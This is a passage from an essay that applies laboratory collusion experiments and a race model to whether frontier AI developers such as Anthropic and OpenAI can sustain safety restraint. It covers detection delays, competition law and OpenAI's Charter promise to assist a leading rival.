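A leader also has the most to lose from restraint that its rivals do not match. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November, so its managers must now explain any loss of position to shareholders. The rise in its share price on the day it announced the delay is weak evidence of the delay's cost, because index funds had to buy the stock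 that day.

Ganglmair and Holcomb's reluctant participants would have given up their lead by sharing, so they most resemble a leading AI developer that hesitates to publish its methods or let others catch up. A slowdown that preserved the lead would be easier to start but less attractive to the followers.

Amodei thinks a company can influence its rivals' safety practices more when it is ahead. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible because that helps them recruit staff and win customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy makes others race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to improve safety. He thinks the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low to justify this. A company that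 believes its lead makes the world safer can treat every threat to that lead as a reason to hurry.

A company decides for itself whether its lead is significant. An American developer may be months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and, by Amodei's estimate, is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If it waits for a comfortable margin over both before slowing down, it may never slow down. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the race model, this concern corresponds to strong enmity, which makes any given lead worth less.

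The Mythos delay is evidence for both views. Anthropic could wait four months because it was ahead, but waiting used up part of that lead. The next delay it announced was shorter, at six weeks, though that figure is a minimum and the delay applied to training rather than release.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Firms in the experiments shared profits over many rounds, whereas the first company to build a much more powerful AI might take most of the gains. There may then be no later profits to reward companies for keeping to an agreement. The experiments are a better comparison if several companies can keep selling similar models. Developers are currently close in capability, which makes this more likely, but the gaps between them could still grow quickly if AI starts to improve itself.

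AI development also differs from a laboratory market in who is harmed. Collusion in the laboratory keeps prices high, which harms buyers but not firms. An AI disaster could hurt the companies that caused it, so a leading developer may choose caution out of self-interest. This weakens the inference from the experiments that the strongest firm will abandon restraint first.

Fonseca and Normann's participants saw every price after each round, but developers cannot see each other's training runs. A company may also keep a finished model internal for months, as ChinaTalk says Anthropic and OpenAI often do. If a rival needs T rounds to notice cheating, the cheat earns D in each of them, and the condition for loyalty becomes

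δ ≥ ((D − C) / (D − N))^(1/T).

For the two equal firms in the first section's Cournot market, the minimum discount factor for collusion rises from 0.53 to 0.73 if detecting cheating takes two rounds, and to 0.81 if it takes three. A company that secretly trained and used a model before releasing its successor could gain an advantage long before anyone responded.

Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. They would need to report on conduct but might not have to reveal how capable each company's models are. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger, because teams that know the race is close may take more risks. OpenAI has suggested publishing a measure of how well its models predict text. According to UA.News, its chief scientist admits that labs calculate this measure differently. Those differences would make cheating harder to spot.

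Frontier AI developers may also have only a few rounds left. Laboratory participants could practise over dozens of rounds, while each generation of frontier models takes months. If the companies expect one generation to decide the race, restraint is hardest to sustain in that generation, and doubt that it will hold then can weaken it earlier. Unlike participants in experiments with a fixed ending, the companies do not know which generation will be the last.

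Competition law limits the method that worked best between unequal participants. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. UA.News reports that an agreement between rivals to slow down might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. One reason for suspicion is the journalist Reed Albergotti's argument, cited in the same article, that a slower pace would help the labs financially because each improvement costs much more than the last. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

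Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency extend the waiting period and block dangerous models, so companies would not have to rely on retaliation as they would under a voluntary agreement. UA.News notes that OpenAI's essay does not specify the government's role or any penalty for companies that break the rules. Critics fear that the leading companies would shape the law against smaller rivals. Amodei says the law should apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he would leave a regulator to set the threshold.

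### Joining the leader instead of racing it

Companies could also reduce the number of competitors. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

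The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so its promise to step aside appears to stand. But Euronews (2026) noticed that the principles OpenAI published that April do not mention stepping aside. In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which OpenAI could do while remaining a competitor.

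The race model can be used to estimate when such a promise would help. Suppose that five teams have capabilities drawn at random from a range of length 1. The average gap between the best and second-best is then 1/6, and between the best and third-best 2/6. If the second team joins the leader and the combined team is only as capable as the leader was, the average lead doubles. With e = 1, the highest average level of safety that the leader can keep also doubles, from 0.17 to 0.33. If the two weakest teams combine without passing the third, the average lead and level of safety stay the same. As in Davis and Holt's markets, the effect depends on which rivals combine and not just on how many remain.

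A lab that is behind still needs a reason to stop competing, such as the side payment that Mason's high-cost firm would have wanted for closing. OpenAI's Charter mentions no payment, though it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It also lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is value-aligned and ahead. When labs are months apart, one that wants to continue can easily conclude that it still has a chance of winning.

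A promise like this would matter most near the end of the race, when ordinary restraint is weakest. Darai and colleagues' participants also merged because they feared a breakdown in the last round, but they lost no income by merging. A developer that stopped competing would have to negotiate its share, and competition authorities might object to the merger.
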